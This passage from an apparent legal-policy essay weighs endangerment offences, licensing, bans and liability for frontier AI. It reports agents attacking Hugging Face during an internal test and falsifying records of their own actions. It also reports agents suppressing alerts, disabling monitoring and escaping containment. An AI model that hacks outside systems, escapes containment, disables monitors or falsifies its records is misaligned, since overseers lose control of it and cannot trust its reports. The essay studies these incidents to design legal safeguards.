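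The offence's wording must also cover internal use. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined other states in a letter demanding answers from OpenAI about the July incident, and warned of powerful systems "released without sufficient safeguards" (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). But the agents attacked during an internal test, so a statute that applied only to "released" systems might not have covered the incident.

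### Where the model strains

An offence of running a model without safeguards may apply too late if training is itself the dangerous act. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score, so a model may learn to cheat if cheating scores well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the agents' misbehaviour. The decision that made the agents dangerous could have come months before the decision that let them out, and different people could have made each one.

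Extending the offence to training as well as later use can partly meet this objection, since a model in training already acts on computers and can escape from them. But a developer cannot know exactly what a model will be able to do before training it, so the duty to contain a training run would have to depend on something known in advance, such as the amount of computing power or the abilities of the previous model.

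**Release.** Punishing a developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. Suppose 10,000 people download them, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster with them. The chance of at least one disaster in the first year is then 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10 per cent. A company could then shut down an online service, but it cannot recall published weights, so the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 63 per cent over ten years if nothing else changes. Better defences could lower that figure, and more downloads would raise it. The threat of prison after publication is weak protection against this kind of risk, so the developer should need approval before publishing.

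Crash data can confirm that drunk driving is generally dangerous, but similar statistics are missing for AI because each new model differs from the last. Even if a company had run ten comparable models without a serious incident, the risk per model could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a risk above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 models without a serious incident.

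The July figures do not solve this. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were in contact with one another, so they amount to one large failure rather than 700. California's count of more than 80 incidents does not include the number of tests that went well. But a rule can be justified without statistics. Nobody needs accident figures to know that a factory press needs a guard, and it is similarly clear that agents able to hack should not run unwatched. The argument is much weaker for fine distinctions, such as whether a model needs two independent monitors or three.

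A safeguard can stop working without the company noticing. The July agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR estimates that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. According to Boone, California's complaint adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

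A manager who honestly believes the monitor is working does not intend to run the model without it and, in most cases, is not grossly negligent. That manager should not be convicted of an endangerment offence. The law can still require the company to attack its own monitors regularly and to keep records where the agents cannot reach them, and it can punish anyone who knowingly skips these steps. But if the agents become better at deception than the company is at testing for it, the public will be in danger even though no one has committed a crime.

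### The case for a ban and the case for liability

Supporters of a ban doubt that adequate safeguards exist. In November, four non-profit groups asked a California court to stop five companies from developing the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the groups call unlawful include letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence. The order they seek would ban development rather than possession, but like a possession offence, it would apply however carefully the companies act.

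*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, 2026) argues that the companies do not fully understand their systems and cannot reliably control them. If that is right, an offence of running a model without adequate safeguards either amounts to a complete ban or allows companies to rely on measures that do not work.

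This argument is serious for models so dangerous that a single failure would be irreversible, but less convincing for the models in the July test. Although their isolation failed, OpenAI's monitors caught another escaping agent within minutes in September, so imperfect safeguards can still make a large difference. A ban would also be harder to verify than the closure of a reactor, because a developer could keep a copy of the weights on a few hard drives. And if no safeguard is adequate for a model, a court or regulator applying the endangerment rule honestly would have to conclude that nobody may run it.

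Those who prefer liability for harm can argue that developers know their own systems better than any legislature. If developers must pay for the damage, they can choose the cheapest effective safeguards, and the law does not need to define a dangerous model. Harm-based liability also does not apply to anyone whose conduct turns out to be harmless.

The argument works for damage that a company can afford. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would cost a trillion dollars, and safeguards that would remove the risk cost 5 billion. The expected damage is 10 billion, so the safeguards are worth buying. But if the company is worth only 100 billion, it can lose no more than that. Its expected loss is then 1 billion, so owners who cared only about money would not buy the safeguards.

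Insurance would normally help to close this gap. But the four groups' complaint quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that an AI catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. The threat of prison could deter managers whatever their company was worth, but under a harm-based offence it would do so only if prosecutors could still find them and prove their fault after the disaster.

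### Using all three

A legislature can combine models, as German weapons law does. A gun owner needs a licence, must store the gun safely and can be guilty of negligent killing if someone else uses it to kill. The licence keeps guns from unreliable people, the storage rule governs reliable people who become careless, and the homicide law applies when both rules have failed.

For AI, the law could combine these approaches by requiring a developer to have a licence to train or hold a model above an exact threshold. Doing either without a licence would be a possession offence. A licensed developer would commit abstract endangerment by running the model without the required containment or monitoring, and would need new approval to publish the weights. An aptitude offence would cover unsafe public services. Ordinary homicide, hacking and liability law would apply whenever harm followed.

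Each rule would then fill gaps left by the others. Inspectors would know from the licence where to look for missing safeguards, the endangerment offence would apply to a licensee who became careless, and liability would compensate victims even when a safeguarded service had broken no rule.

Combining these approaches also has drawbacks. Licensing favours large companies, which can afford the lawyers and the tests, and it may keep out a small rival with a safer model. It can also create a "permit shield" like the one that protects German polluters, if a developer escapes liability by complying with outdated conditions. The licence should therefore protect the developer only from liability for the possession offence, and the developer should still have a duty to respond to new dangers.

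Overlapping rules can also punish the same conduct more than once. If agents escape from an unmonitored test and cause a death, the developer's managers might face charges of breaking the licence conditions, endangerment and negligent killing, while the company pays a regulatory fine. The German racing offence avoids much of this by treating danger and death as more serious forms of one crime, all in the same provision. An AI offence could do the same, with a modest penalty for the missing safeguard, a higher one if someone was in concrete danger, and the highest if someone died.
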